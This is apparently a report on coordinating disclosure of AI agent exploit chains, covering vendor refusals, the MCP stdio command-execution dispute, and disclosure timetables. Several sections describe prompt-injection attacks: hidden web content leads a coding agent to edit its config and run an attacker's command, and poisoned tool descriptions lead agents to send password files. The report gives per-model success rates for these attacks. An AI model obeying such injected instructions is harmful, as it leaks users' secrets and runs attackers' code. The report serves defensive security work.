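| User approval | The user saw the action and agreed to it | Did the request show what would happen? |
| Containment by a sandbox | The attacker's code can't reach anything that matters | Which data and connections are inside the sandbox? |

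Vendors that refuse responsibility usually get the facts right. They are right to refuse if another party can break the chain more easily, knows that the job is theirs, and has a method that works. These conditions are harder to establish, but if they hold, the finder should take the report to that party.

### What vendors exclude in advance

Some vendors decide which reports to refuse before any arrive. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from lists by the market research company Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

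Whether a flaw is in scope depends heavily on how the policy names it. Flaws defined by their result, such as unauthorised access to data, were in scope in 91% of mentions. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, jailbreaking in 3 of 11 and hallucination in 1 of 7. Since a prompt injection can cause unauthorised access to data, a vendor might accept or reject the same attack depending on which name the report uses. It is therefore better for a finder to open a report with what the attacker obtained than with how the attacker manipulated the model.

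The policies also give reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors excluded flaws without a demonstrable impact, and seven excluded what they considered expected behaviour of the model. Five cited a lack of reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. The numbers are small, and the study covers the policies only to August 2025. Asking for impact and reproducibility is reasonable, and the finder in the four-party case could meet both demands by showing 14 stolen passwords in 20 runs. But a finder can't use test results to rebut a claim of "expected behaviour", because the vendor already agrees about what happened.

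Piao and colleagues identify nine companies as active supporters of AI flaw reports. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among them, but all three have turned down reports about agent exploit chains. Companies write their flaw-reporting policies for flaws in their own products, which helps explain the refusals. Of the 140 AI flaws that these policies mention, only five concern the supply chain.

### How an MCP host starts a local server

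The best-documented dispute over intended behaviour concerns stdio, the arrangement in which a host starts an MCP server on its own computer. The host gives the operating system a command, typically a program such as Python and the file it should run. The security company Cantina shows from the code that the official Python SDK starts the process using the program name, arguments and environment settings it receives from the application.

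A developer who writes the command into the application controls what runs. But many applications let users add their own servers by entering a command on a settings page or in a configuration file. On a personal laptop, this gives users no new access, since they could run the same command anyway. If a company puts the application on a web server, though, the person filling in the settings page may be a customer or a stranger, and the command runs on the company's machine.

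OX Security found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers entered a command that didn't start a working MCP server, and the application ran it before returning an error. GPT Researcher used a library from LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents. The researchers first suspected that library, then traced the behaviour to the official SDK underneath it.

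*Ox Security Report*, a flyingpenguin blog post, condemns executing a program before validating it. That order is hard to avoid because a host can't tell whether an unknown program is an MCP server without starting it, so the danger depends on who gets to choose the program.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several ways an outsider can make that choice. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who asked, and anyone with the token could add a server and run a command. LangFlow's makers meant it for local use, but the researchers found 915 copies on the public internet. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only network connections in its web form, but its code still accepted stdio. The researchers altered the form's request and ran a command on Letta's production servers. DocsGPT had the same weakness, and both companies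 have fixed their websites.

OX Security made more than 30 disclosures and ran commands on six live services. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* has grown to list 12 products with CVE numbers. The larger figures in the company's publicity, over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, need more care. flyingpenguin gives 7,374 as the number of servers confirmed on the public internet. The download figure includes downloads by developers who wrote a fixed command into their application and are not vulnerable to this attack.

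### Anthropic's reply and the safer defaults

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, later told the company it planned to publish, heard no objection, and published in mid-April. Anthropic had replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default", according to OX's full report as quoted by flyingpenguin. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that this description reached the public through OX, and reports that Anthropic had issued no statement of its own and had put only the word "expected" on the record.

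ITPro quotes a different reply to OX, in which Anthropic rejected the report because the attack needs "explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic was responding to an attack on a code editor, where an agent edits a configuration file. Its reason doesn't apply to LangFlow, where the attacker sends the configuration straight to the server and nobody approves anything.

MCPProxy (2026), a vendor's blog post that is otherwise critical of Anthropic, concedes that Anthropic is correct in a narrow technical sense. Starting a process means running a command, and Anthropic could not remove that without replacing the transport and breaking the hundreds of servers that depend on it. The SDK also receives only text, so it can't tell whether the computer's owner or a stranger typed it, but the application can. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, quotes Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity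 at Ulster University, who thinks the problem looks more like an application's failure to check its input than a bug in the protocol.

OX Security had not asked Anthropic to remove the transport, however. It proposed several narrower changes, and they are not equally good.

One of OX's proposals was a list in the SDK of programs that a host may start. Flowise, an application for building agents, already permitted only a few programs and stripped out special characters. The researchers got past this filter in one step, because one of the permitted programs accepts a further command as an option. flyingpenguin treats this as proof that application developers can't carry the burden of preventing these attacks. The bypass counts at least as strongly against OX's own proposal. MCP servers commonly start through general-purpose programs such as Python, which can run almost anything, so a list that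 let ordinary servers start would also let an attacker's command through. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's strongest technical argument is that filtering would either break the transport or move the attack one layer down.

Another proposal was to let users choose only from complete commands, including arguments, that the developer had set up beforehand. This would have stopped the Flowise bypass and the LangFlow attack. A web application could adopt the rule with little inconvenience, but it is too restrictive for everyone who uses the SDK because it would defeat the purpose of a desktop host, whose users want to add servers that the host's maker has never heard of.

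The proposal requiring the least work was to make developers set a flag, with a name like "allow unsafe command execution", before their application could start a server with a command taken from outside. The SDK can't easily tell a fixed command from a variable one, so most applications that use stdio would probably have to set the flag. Existing applications would stop working until their developers added it, and careless developers would add it without thinking. The flag would not have helped Flowise, whose developers already knew about the danger, but it would have alerted developers who didn't know while they were writing the code. Letta's developers might also have noticed that a website offering only network connections had no reason to enable it.

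Anthropic was right that starting a program is not a bug, and it had good reason to reject the list of programs. Its claim that the default was secure is harder to accept, because the SDK ran whatever it received without warning developers at the point where they needed it. A flag would have provided that warning and required about one line of code per application.

By the time OX published, Anthropic had updated its security policy to advise developers to use MCP adapters with caution, particularly those for stdio, but it had not changed the code. The Model Context Protocol project has since explained that its SDKs don't protect a host from a local server because a malicious one "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Anyone who runs a server with reduced rights has to enforce that separation themselves. This fairly describes what a host and a server can do to each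 other, but in OX's cases an outsider picks the command before there is any server to trust.

### What application developers can be expected to do

Other vendors besides Anthropic also refused. OX Security published a partial list of 13 projects whose maintainers rejected its reports. Six are protocols or libraries, including LangChain's adapters, FastMCP and toolkits from Amazon and NVIDIA. Four are coding agents: Gemini CLI, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The other three are applications, OpenHands, PromptFoo and Firebase Studio. Maintainers argued that the system lets users run code by design, that developers who use a transport are responsible for their own applications, or that the code runs in a sandbox. The list doesn't match reasons to projects, but flyingpenguin quotes a few replies. LangChain wrote that checking untrusted input is "the responsibility of the application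 author". FastMCP's maintainers replied that stdio starts a process by design, in line with the MCP specification.

Several application developers were able to do what LangChain asked. LiteLLM, which connects applications to many models, released a repaired version, as did Bisheng, where anyone could register an account and add a server. These developers were well placed to act because they knew that their settings pages accepted input from strangers. LangFlow was slower: the researchers reported the flaw on 11 January and, after repeated attempts to reach the maintainers, got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March. Upsonic, whose list of permitted programs failed in the same way as Flowise's, only added a warning for users.

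But all of them acted after someone warned them, and the duty is harder to defend for developers who have had no warning. OX Security's researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers." The company lists 12 products from its own research and five in which other researchers had separately reported flaws involving untrusted stdio input. One of the five is MCP Inspector, the protocol project's own testing tool. If the developers of 17 products misuse the same mechanism, and some of them work on the protocol itself, the design of the mechanism is part of the cause.

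Curran mostly agrees with Anthropic about where the fault lies, but he told Muncaster that fixing the problem in applications means fixing it at thousands of integration points, and that misconfigurations will persist for years. A warning in the SDK would complement those fixes by reducing the number of new cases, but only an application's developer can close an existing one. Whatever Anthropic does to the SDK, LangFlow is still responsible for putting a proper login in front of a page that can run commands.

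### User approval in code editors

In a code editor, an outside attacker usually acts through text that the agent reads. A prompt injection in that text can make the agent edit a configuration file and add an MCP server that runs the attacker's command, as in Rehberger's attack from one agent to another.

OX Security found this weakness in Windsurf, Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but only Windsurf received a CVE number, because its agent can change the file without asking the user. The other products ask at least once, and by their makers' standards an attack that the user has permitted is not a vulnerability. According to flyingpenguin, Cursor answered "By design" because the user must accept the edit. Google called the problem in Gemini CLI a known issue that it didn't plan to fix soon. That decision about priorities doesn't settle whether the flaw is real.

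In the Windsurf attack, the victim copies a harmless-looking prompt from the attacker's website and gives it to the editor's agent. When the agent fetches the site, it receives different content with hidden instructions. The agent then edits the configuration file without showing the victim the change, and the new entry runs its command immediately. The attack is only loosely "zero-click", since the victim has to copy the prompt, but the victim never gets a chance to refuse the dangerous step. OX's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, told Muncaster that Windsurf's security team did not respond to the disclosure, and the flaw was still unpatched in May 2026. Cursor has its own CVE number from 2025, for a related flaw that other researchers reported.

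User approval is a good defence when the request tells users what they are agreeing to, for example that a program from an unfamiliar website is about to start on their computer. OX found that users could allow the edit without knowing what the file contained or what it was for. Someone who accepts a change to a file called `mcp.json` may think they are only changing settings, when they are in effect agreeing to run a program. The vendors' rule doesn't distinguish between users who understood the request and users who didn't. CVSS handles this more sensibly, because it lowers the score of an attack that needs the user's help without excluding the attack altogether.

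The defence also depends on the user still being asked for approval, which is doubtful in Anthropic's auto mode. Unless that mode makes an exception for files that can start programs, its users are no longer asked for the consent on which the refusal rests.

### Code that runs in a sandbox

Some vendors told OX Security that the attacker's command would run only inside a sandbox, such as a Docker container, and so could not reach other customers' data. OX Security accepts this but objects that an attacker could still mine cryptocurrency, get free computing power, or send traffic through the vendor's machines to hide where it came from.

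Those harms fall mainly on the vendor, which can limit them by capping each account's computing time and outgoing connections. A service built to run its customers' code already gives every customer the same power, so a stranger who opens an account and runs a program there is using the service as intended. When the sandbox holds only the attacker's own work, this is the strongest of the five grounds for refusing responsibility.

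The sandbox argument is much weaker for an agent that works on somebody's behalf, because the agent needs that person's files and credentials inside the sandbox, and often a connection to the outside, to be useful. In the Slack case, a container around the coding agent would have protected the rest of the laptop but not an API key in the project folder, because the agent read the key and posted it with tools it was allowed to use. A finder who receives this argument from a vendor should repeat the test with a fake secret placed where the user's own data would be. If the secret still gets out, the sandbox does not prevent the theft.

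### Trusted servers and poisoned tool descriptions

In November 2026, Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace presented *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, the most systematic record of vendor refusals. The paper covers attacks in which a malicious MCP server hides an instruction in a tool's description, which the framework passes to the model to explain what the tool is for. A poisoned description might include an instruction to send the contents of a password file to a web address before answering the user. The model may then follow the instruction using a legitimate tool from another server.

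The recipients of the researchers' five disclosures gave these reasons for rejecting them.

| Recipient | What the report was about | Reply | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK maintainers | A "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool after the user has accepted it | The host should review tool calls, because the attacker would control any notice of the change | Implementer's duty |
| LangChain | Whether the information that servers supply is authentic | The library should pass the information on exactly as it arrives and is the wrong place to check it | Intended behaviour |
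| LangChain | Code that skips the check on inputs to MCP tools | The code works as intended | Intended behaviour |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | A server that changes the definition of a tool's inputs | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted | Trusted component |
| deepset, for Haystack | Poisoned tool descriptions | This is trusted configuration, and users should vet servers like any other outside service | Trusted component |

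Microsoft's argument is strong when the server runs on the user's own computer. Such a server can read the password file directly, so the attacker doesn't need to trick a model into reading it. This applies even to the researchers' own experiment, in which the malicious server ran on the same machine as the agent. But the same poisoned description can come from a remote server that has no access to the user's files. In that case it gives the attacker access they didn't have, because the agent can read files that the server can't.

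deepset's comparison with other outside services breaks down at the same point. A conventional program that asks a weather service for a forecast does only what its programmer wrote, whatever the service sends back. An agent may take a sentence in the reply as a reason to use its other tools.

Vetting is also harder than the reply implies. OX Security got a test version of a malicious server into nine of the 11 MCP marketplaces it tried. Bustan recommends the official GitHub registry, which he says doesn't accept unvetted uploads, but a server can still change its descriptions after a user has inspected them. An honest server can also pass along malicious text. In the GitHub leak, GitHub's own server delivered an issue written by a stranger.

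The SDK maintainers were right that a warning sent by the attacker's server is useless, since a malicious server would not send it. But a host could detect the change without the server's help. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each description and alerting the user when it no longer matches. The SDKs could offer this to every host. The researchers haven't tested how well it works or how often legitimate updates would trigger alerts. Although deepset rejected the report, it usefully promised to explain the trust it places in servers more clearly in its documentation.

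### What the frameworks could have done

Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 12 frameworks and 18 models to find out which part of an agent resists poisoned tools. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a tool call that served the attacker or contacted the attacker's address. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time on nine of the frameworks, while success rates across models ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

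These results support LangChain's description of itself as something that passes information along. None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions, and the choice of model mattered far more than that of framework. Frameworks may still be able to help, since Pydantic AI had a lower rate than those nine, though by accident. It refuses a server whose tool has the same name as one already connected, and some of the attacks relied on copying a name.

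The researchers also built a scanner of the kind they think frameworks should have. It flags descriptions that are unusually long, contain encoded text, or read like instructions, such as a command followed by the name of a tool. It stopped 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they legitimately mentioned another tool. At that rate, a user who connected a server with 40 tools would see about three false warnings. The scanner missed attacks in other languages, attacks phrased as company policy, and attacks that arrived in a tool's results, and an attacker who knew the rules could choose one of those. A framework maker could reasonably decline to block tools on this evidence. Declining to offer the scanner as an option would be harder to justify, since it takes almost no resources to run and catches the crudest attacks.

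Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that nobody owns the problem because each layer delegates security to the next, with the frameworks leaving it to the model providers. The part about model providers is their interpretation, since none of the replies they quote mentions one. The SDK maintainers assigned responsibility to the host, deepset to the user, and LangChain, in its reply to OX, to the application's author. The five reports went only to frameworks and the SDK. The researchers record none to a model provider or the maker of a finished host, so the rejections don't show that those companies would also have refused.

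OX Security did write to the makers of hosts, about a different attack, and Cursor's reply left the decision to the user. Together, the two sets of replies shift responsibility from the SDK to the application, and then to the user, who sees a request to edit a file. The most effective resistance in the tests came from models, whose makers had received none of these five reports. Customers cannot insist on this resistance. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider guarantees it by contract, and a model update could weaken it without any change to the surrounding frameworks or servers.

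## Agreeing on a timetable among several vendors

Vendors that accept a report rarely finish their fixes on the same day, and a vendor that rejects it may never start. If the finder publishes early, attackers learn about a chain that still works, but waiting leaves users exposed to an attack that many of them could prevent by changing a setting. The established advice on choosing a date comes mostly from cases where many vendors had the same bug, so parts of it don't fit a composed chain.

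### The FIRST guidelines

FIRST developed its multi-party guidelines with the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration and published version 1.1 in spring 2020. The guidelines cover finders, vendors, coordinators, users and "defenders", meaning anyone responsible for protecting systems, such as a network administrator or the maker of a security product. Vendors are "peers" if they build on the same component or independently implement the same technology.

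However many vendors are involved, everyone should publish a disclosure policy with timelines, acknowledge each message, and avoid relying on a single contact person. The vendor or coordinator should keep the finder informed of progress and anything that might change the publication date.

FIRST wants vendors to have a "reasonable" embargo period to investigate and prepare fixes, unless there is clear evidence of attacks or earlier publication, but it doesn't give a number of days. It also describes a compromise between secrecy and full publication, in which a finder or vendor announces that a flaw exists, which product has it, how bad the effects could be and when details will follow. The OpenSSL project did this on 28 April 2016, five days before it released fixes for several serious flaws. Such notices are common when so many vendors are involved that the flaw would be hard to keep secret.

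When details get out early, FIRST advises vendors to prioritize the fix, ask the finder how much is public, and issue an interim advisory with any workaround they have. A group that shares vulnerability information can expel a member who leaks it. Deliberate early publication seems to be rare. In a survey of about 400 researchers that FIRST cites, 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% published everything without waiting for a fix.

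FIRST recommends using a coordinator when a case involves many vendors, when one of them can't be reached, or when the finder and a vendor disagree. If several coordinators get involved, one should lead.

### What changes for a composed chain

Some of this advice assumes that the vendors share a defect. For example, FIRST asks vendors to track the outside components in their products so that they can tell whom a flaw affects. But in the four-party case, the maker of the code editor could track every library in its product and still not know that a customer's agent reads feedback from a public web form.

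| Decision | Flaw in a shared component | Composed chain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the vendors | Look up which products contain the component | Trace the steps and test each repair |
| Order of repairs | The component's maker first, then the products built on it | Usually any order |
| Who benefits from one vendor's repair | That vendor's own users | Everyone whose chain passes through the repaired step, if the repair is sufficient |
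| What a patch reveals | The same defect in other products | Which step the attack depends on |
| When the embargo can end | Most vendors have a fix | A sufficient repair is available |

A repair is sufficient here if it breaks the chain without help from any other vendor. In the four-party case, only the editor's maker and the chat platform could make such a repair.

FIRST warns that one vendor's fix can reveal the same flaw in other vendors' products. The warning still applies to a composed chain, because any step can involve a flaw that other products share. For example, other editors that post to the same chat platform may also have left previews on. FIRST's example is httpoxy, a flaw in the way web servers pass information to programs. Researchers discovered it in 2001 and kept rediscovering it, but nobody checked products for it thoroughly until an exploit appeared in 2016. The resulting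 investigation produced 14 CVE numbers.

### Four stages and three shared facts

In *A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (MPCVD)* (2022), Householder and Spring, then at CERT/CC, worked out the possible histories of a disclosure and ranked them by how well they protect users. In their model, each vendor moves through four stages in order: unaware of the flaw, aware of it, fix ready, and fix deployed. Three yes-or-no facts apply to the case as a whole: whether the public knows about the flaw, whether anyone has published a working exploit, and whether anyone has observed attacks.

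A vendor can be at any of four stages, and the three facts have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, so a case with one vendor has 4 × 8 = 32 possible states. CERT/CC's *Case State Model Definition* lists all 32. With N vendors, each at any of the four stages, there are 4<sup>N</sup> × 8 possible states, or 2,048 for four vendors.

Some of these states can't last, because the model assumes that publishing an exploit also makes the flaw public and that a vendor learns of a flaw no later than the public does. Removing the states that break these assumptions leaves 20 of the 32 for one vendor and 836 of the 2,048 for four. The assumption about vendors is optimistic for the independent developer in the four-party case, who might be on holiday when the flaw becomes public.

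The best outcome in this model is that vendors deploy a fix before the public learns of the flaw. That is realistic for a chat platform or a hosted model, whose owner can update it for everyone. The maker of an installed editor usually has to tell users to update, which also alerts attackers that a flaw exists. The next best outcome is that a fix is ready before publication.

The model records each vendor's progress but not whether the attack still works. This makes little difference for a shared flaw, because all users are safe only when all four vendors have deployed their fixes, which is one of the 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 combinations of vendor stages. The four-party chain, however, stops working once either the editor's maker or the chat platform has deployed its fix, which is true in 256 − (3 × 3 × 4 × 4) = 112 combinations. These counts aren't probabilities, but they show why a finder should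 also record whether a composed chain still works.

The difference also affects when to publish. CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD* discusses a case in which four of five vendors have fixes ready. Coordinators tend to default to a simple majority, adjusted for where the users and the greatest risks are. In the four-party case, a majority is three vendors, although one vendor's fix could be enough to break the chain. In another chain, three vendors might be ready while the only one whose fix would break it has barely started. Coordinators would do better to check whether the available fixes break the chain than to count vendors.

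CERT/CC also proposes judging a multi-vendor case by whether the typical vendor did well and whether results varied little between vendors. This is a fair test for a shared flaw because it shows whether some vendors' customers were less well protected than others. But a composed case would score poorly if one vendor broke the chain quickly and the others sensibly did nothing.

### Separate tracks for reports and embargoes

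*Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposes a protocol based on this model. Vultron tracks each participant's handling of the report separately from the embargo, which all participants share. Householder sums up the protocol in one recommendation, that participants tell each other whenever their status changes.

A report starts as "received". The recipient judges whether it is valid, accepts or defers work on it if it is, and eventually closes it. The embargo begins when one participant proposes a date and the others accept it. Participants can propose a new date later, but the old one stands until they agree on a replacement.

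These tracks greatly increase the number of possible states. The formula in CERT/CC's *States* multiplies 40 shared states (eight combinations of facts times five embargo stages) by 3 for each finder, 16 for each vendor whose users install its fixes, and 20 for each vendor that deploys its own. A case with one finder and one vendor of the first kind has 1,920 possible states. The four-party case, with two vendors of each kind, has 40 × 3 × 16<sup>2</sup> × 20<sup>2</sup>, or about 12 million. The size of this number helps explain why Householder wants participants to announce every change.

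Suppose the chat platform rejects the report because its previews work as designed. In Vultron, the platform would normally mark the report invalid. That status is meant to be temporary, so that the finder can send more evidence before the platform closes the report. If the platform agreed that it had a vulnerability but didn't want to work on it now, it would mark the report valid and deferred.

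Neither label fits well, because the platform disputes only whether its product is at fault. The other vendors might take "invalid" to mean that the finder got the facts wrong. The finder should therefore tell them the platform's reason as well as its decision.

Rejecting the report doesn't end the embargo. If a company has nothing left to do, Householder advises it to keep the report open, marked as invalid or deferred, until the embargo ends. If it closes the report anyway, it should tell the others whether it will still keep the attack secret. But an embargo is voluntary and has no legal force, and a company may leave at any time. The platform could reject the report and then discuss the attack in public while the editor's maker was still working on a fix.

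The finder can reduce this risk by asking each company to accept a publication date before sending it the details, which Vultron allows. A company may reasonably hesitate to promise silence about a report it hasn't read. An embargo that lasts only long enough to assess the report is easier to accept, and the parties can extend it afterwards.

Under Vultron, participants who want different embargo dates start with the earliest. If the finder offers 30 days and the editor's maker wants 60, they already agree on the first 30. The maker should accept the 30 days and then ask for more, because refusing could leave it with no embargo at all. When there are several proposals, the participants consider them from earliest to latest and keep the latest one that everyone accepts.

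This is a sensible way to secure an initial agreement, but it shouldn't decide the final date of a composed case, because the vendor with the least work to do may want the shortest embargo even though its repair does nothing to stop the attack. Householder's advice on newcomers can also cause problems. Under that advice, if a vendor's policy is to publish within seven days and the embargo has three weeks left, the other participants can wait two weeks before telling it. The delay matters little if the vendor only needs to know about the chain, but a vendor whose repair would break the chain loses two of the three weeks it could have spent working on it. It is better to ask the vendor for an exception to its policy, which Vultron also allows.

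An embargo must end when the flaw becomes public, and it should normally end once someone observes attacks that use it. Householder leaves room for judgement after attacks are observed because a small group of attackers may be keeping the method to themselves, and publication could help other attackers more than it helps users. Participants may also end the embargo early when enough vendors are ready.

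### A dated example with four vendors

Suppose the finder in the four-party case sends the reports on 1 March 2027, after all four companies have agreed to an embargo until 15 April. The dates below are invented.

| Date | Day | What happens | Does the attack still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 5 | The server's developer stops returning spam and labels feedback as text from outsiders | Yes |
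| 13 March | 12 | The chat platform refuses to change its previews | Yes |
| 31 March | 30 | The editor's maker releases an update that turns off previews for its agent's posts | Only in copies without the update, unless a colleague clicks the link |
| 30 April | 60 | The model provider deploys a model trained to resist the attack | Less often, in editors that still allow previews |

The finder could publish when the first repair sufficient to stop the attack is released on 31 March, at the fixed deadline on 15 April, or after the last repair on 30 April. An earlier repair is released on 6 March, but publishing then would reveal an attack that no available update could stop.

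What attackers can learn from each update matters as much as its release date. The server's update reveals little, because removing spam is routine and labeling text from outsiders suggests only that the developer has heard of prompt injection. The finder can therefore treat the spam bug as a separate case. Householder advises against splitting a case when publishing one part early would reveal the rest, but early publication is unlikely to do that here.

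The editor's update reveals much more, because anyone who compares the old and new versions can see that the agent's posts no longer produce previews. A competent attacker would recognise that as a defence against data theft and might try the same attack on other editors. From 31 March, the embargo becomes less effective each day at hiding the attack from attackers, while users still aren't told about it.

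| Publication date | Users of the repaired editor | Users of other vulnerable editors |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Learn why to update on the day the update appears | Can use a workaround, but their editors may have no fix |
| 15 April | May go 15 days without knowing the update is urgent | Their makers have 15 more days to prepare, if the finder has told them |
| 30 April | May go 30 days without knowing | Get a more resistant model, but attackers have had a month to study the update |

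Publishing on 31 March is the best of the three options for users of the repaired editor. If the editor updates automatically, waiting a few more days would let most copies install the fix first. Waiting until 30 April would only reduce the attack's success rate, and only for some users. If a model provider asks for the extra month, the finder should probably refuse. The request would be reasonable if the vendors shared a flaw, a case in which Householder advises accepting extensions that let slower vendors catch up.

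The strongest reason to wait is to protect users of other editors. A repair by the chat platform would have protected them all, but since the refusal on 13 March, their protection depends on each editor's maker. The finder should therefore use the remaining 18 days to test the most popular editors and bring the makers of vulnerable ones into the embargo. If one of those makers could finish its repair a week after 31 March, it would be worth delaying both the update and the announcement that long. Delaying only the announcement would help much less, because the update would reveal the attack route.

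The finder can also publish in stages. The announcement on 31 March has to mention link previews, because users need to know what to turn off, but the finder could hold back the planted text until the model provider has finished. Holding it back wouldn't stop a skilled attacker, but less skilled ones would have to write and test their own instructions.

The fixed deadline is still useful because the editor's maker might need 50 days instead of 30. The parties could agree to publish when a sufficient repair is available, and on 15 April at the latest. With the dates above, they would publish on 31 March. A 90-day deadline would fall on 30 May, a month after the last repair, and by itself would give the editor's maker little reason to hurry.

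The case for waiting until 30 April would be stronger if all four companies had instead used the same faulty library, with the same repair times and the same refusal. Two of the four products would have a fix by 31 March and three by 30 April. The extra month would give all users of the third product a complete repair before publication. The fourth product would never have a fix, so waiting for every vendor would mean never publishing.

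### How the CERT Coordination Center runs a case

Finders often come to CERT/CC after failing to reach a vendor, though some go there first because their case involves several vendors. CERT/CC checks that the report is credible and within its scope, works out which vendors may be affected, notifies them, and negotiates an embargo if one is needed. Vendors may then notify their own suppliers or customers. When the participants can't agree on a date, they can ask CERT/CC to act as a neutral lead.

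A case with four vendors would be small. According to Householder, CERT/CC has handled cases with about 200 vendors, which is large for it but not unusual. In December 2021 it notified around 1,600 vendors about a flaw in log4j, a logging component that many programs use, after the flaw had become public. Such numbers are manageable partly because a coordinator can send every vendor much the same message, whereas the vendors in a composed chain need different evidence.

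CERT/CC is willing to include people other than the affected vendors, which suits composed chains. Some companies' policies allow them to share a report only with vendors whose products are affected. Householder thinks this works in simple cases but can exclude the people who understand a problem best, since they may work elsewhere. In the four-party case, a strict reading of such a policy could exclude the model provider, because the model has no defect in the usual sense. Yet the provider's engineers are the most likely to know whether a small change to the planted text would get around a fix.

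A coordinator has to find the vendors, which can be especially hard with AI systems. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) discusses VU#425163, a CERT/CC note about a weakness that machine-learning researchers had known about for years. Nobody could easily notify particular vendors because no list showed which products used which algorithms. Agent chains have a similar problem because users choose their own combination of editor, MCP servers and chat platform. CERT/CC could contact the makers of popular editors, but it couldn't look up which customers had connected those editors to a public feedback form.

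*FLARE-AI* points to Vultron as a formal model for flaws that affect several AI systems at once. Vultron's separate tracks and rules for changing an embargo would also help with a composed chain. However, Vultron does not record which vendors' repairs are sufficient, so a coordinator would have to learn this from the finder's tests.

### PHP2Shell and the strain on embargoes

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released fixes for two flaws known together as PHP2Shell. Researchers had used AI to help find the flaws and develop exploits. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) cites a report from Amazon Web Services of attempts to exploit the flaws before they became public. Amazon wasn't sure whether any attempt had succeeded on a real system.

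The evidence doesn't show that the attackers used AI, and Syed and Khan warn against assuming they did. The attempts show that attackers can target a flaw before publication even when only one project has to fix it. When four vendors are involved, more people know the details and may need to keep them secret for longer.

Syed and Khan observe that AI can produce plausible reports faster than maintainers can check them, so vendors with growing queues will want longer embargoes. But AI also makes long embargoes riskier, because if one researcher can use it to find a chain, so can someone else. Kaplan independently rediscovered the attack from one coding agent to another, which shows that this can happen with agent chains.

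For composed chains, the second pressure should usually count for more. A small repair may be enough, such as the four lines that would have fixed Anthropic's Slack server, and much of the delay comes from deciding which vendor should make it. A finder could give vendors a week to reproduce the attack and say whether they will act, then base the rest of the timetable on their answers. A vendor that needs to redesign a feature could ask for more time and explain why.

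Syed and Khan propose software that limits who can release what during an embargo. Each approval covers one version of the evidence, one set of recipients and one exact text, and any important change requires a new approval. If the finder in the example added the maker of another editor to the recipients, someone would have to decide whether that company should receive the planted text.

In a test on 675 invented requests, a prototype allowed all 25 valid ones and blocked the other 650. Without its check on recipients, it let through 25 requests that it should have blocked. The tests show that the software follows its own rules, but not that it would prevent leaks in practice. PHP's maintainers didn't use it, and an authorised recipient could still leak what they had been given.

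The proposal also lets a designated person issue a short warning in an emergency while the investigation continues. The companies in the four-party case could prepare one on the first day, telling administrators to turn off link previews for messages from agents. Administrators could do this before any vendor had finished a repair. It would still help after the editor's update appeared, because a programmer who leaves the editor open for weeks could still be running the old version. Syed and Khan make a similar point about PHP, where installing a patched version doesn't prove that the old process has stopped running.

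## What can be done after a vendor refuses

If the editor's maker in the four-party case refuses the report, as the chat platform did, nobody will be working on a repair that would break the chain. The finder can still request a CVE number without the maker's agreement, look for smaller repairs elsewhere, publish the attack, or check whether the law requires a company to act.

### A CVE number without the vendor's agreement

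Anyone can request a CVE number, which can alert customers through their scanning tools, though it doesn't fix the flaw. Some vendors and research companies are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which assign these numbers. A research company's scope as a CNA covers flaws it has found, unless a more specific CNA covers them. Under the current rules of the CVE Program, in force since 25 August 2026, the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign a number. If the editor's maker is a CNA, the finder has to ask it first.

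What the finder can do after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public.

| Is the flaw public? | The maker's answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No | There is no vulnerability | The finder must appeal |
| No | There is one, but the maker won't assign a number | A finder who is a CNA with suitable scope can assign one, or the finder can ask a CNA of last resort |
| Yes | The maker won't assign a number, or doesn't reply within 72 hours | A Root, which supervises a group of CNAs, must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA assign the number |

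Publication therefore improves the finder's position, because a Root has to look at the case. The 72-hour deadline may help less than it seems to. According to CVE Board minutes (2026) written before the current rules, it starts only once someone has determined that the flaw is a vulnerability, and vendors usually dispute that in an agent chain.

The CVE Program's first appeal procedure (2022) gives a CNA three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally five more to decide. The finder can then appeal to the Root, to the Root above it, and finally to a Council of Roots, which may decline to hear the case. The program issued clearer guidelines in 2025.

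Appeals can work. The same Board minutes describe a vendor that did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability. Another CNA took the dispute to MITRE on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. The minutes don't identify the companies or the flaw. However, many finders don't have the help of an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers, as this researcher did.

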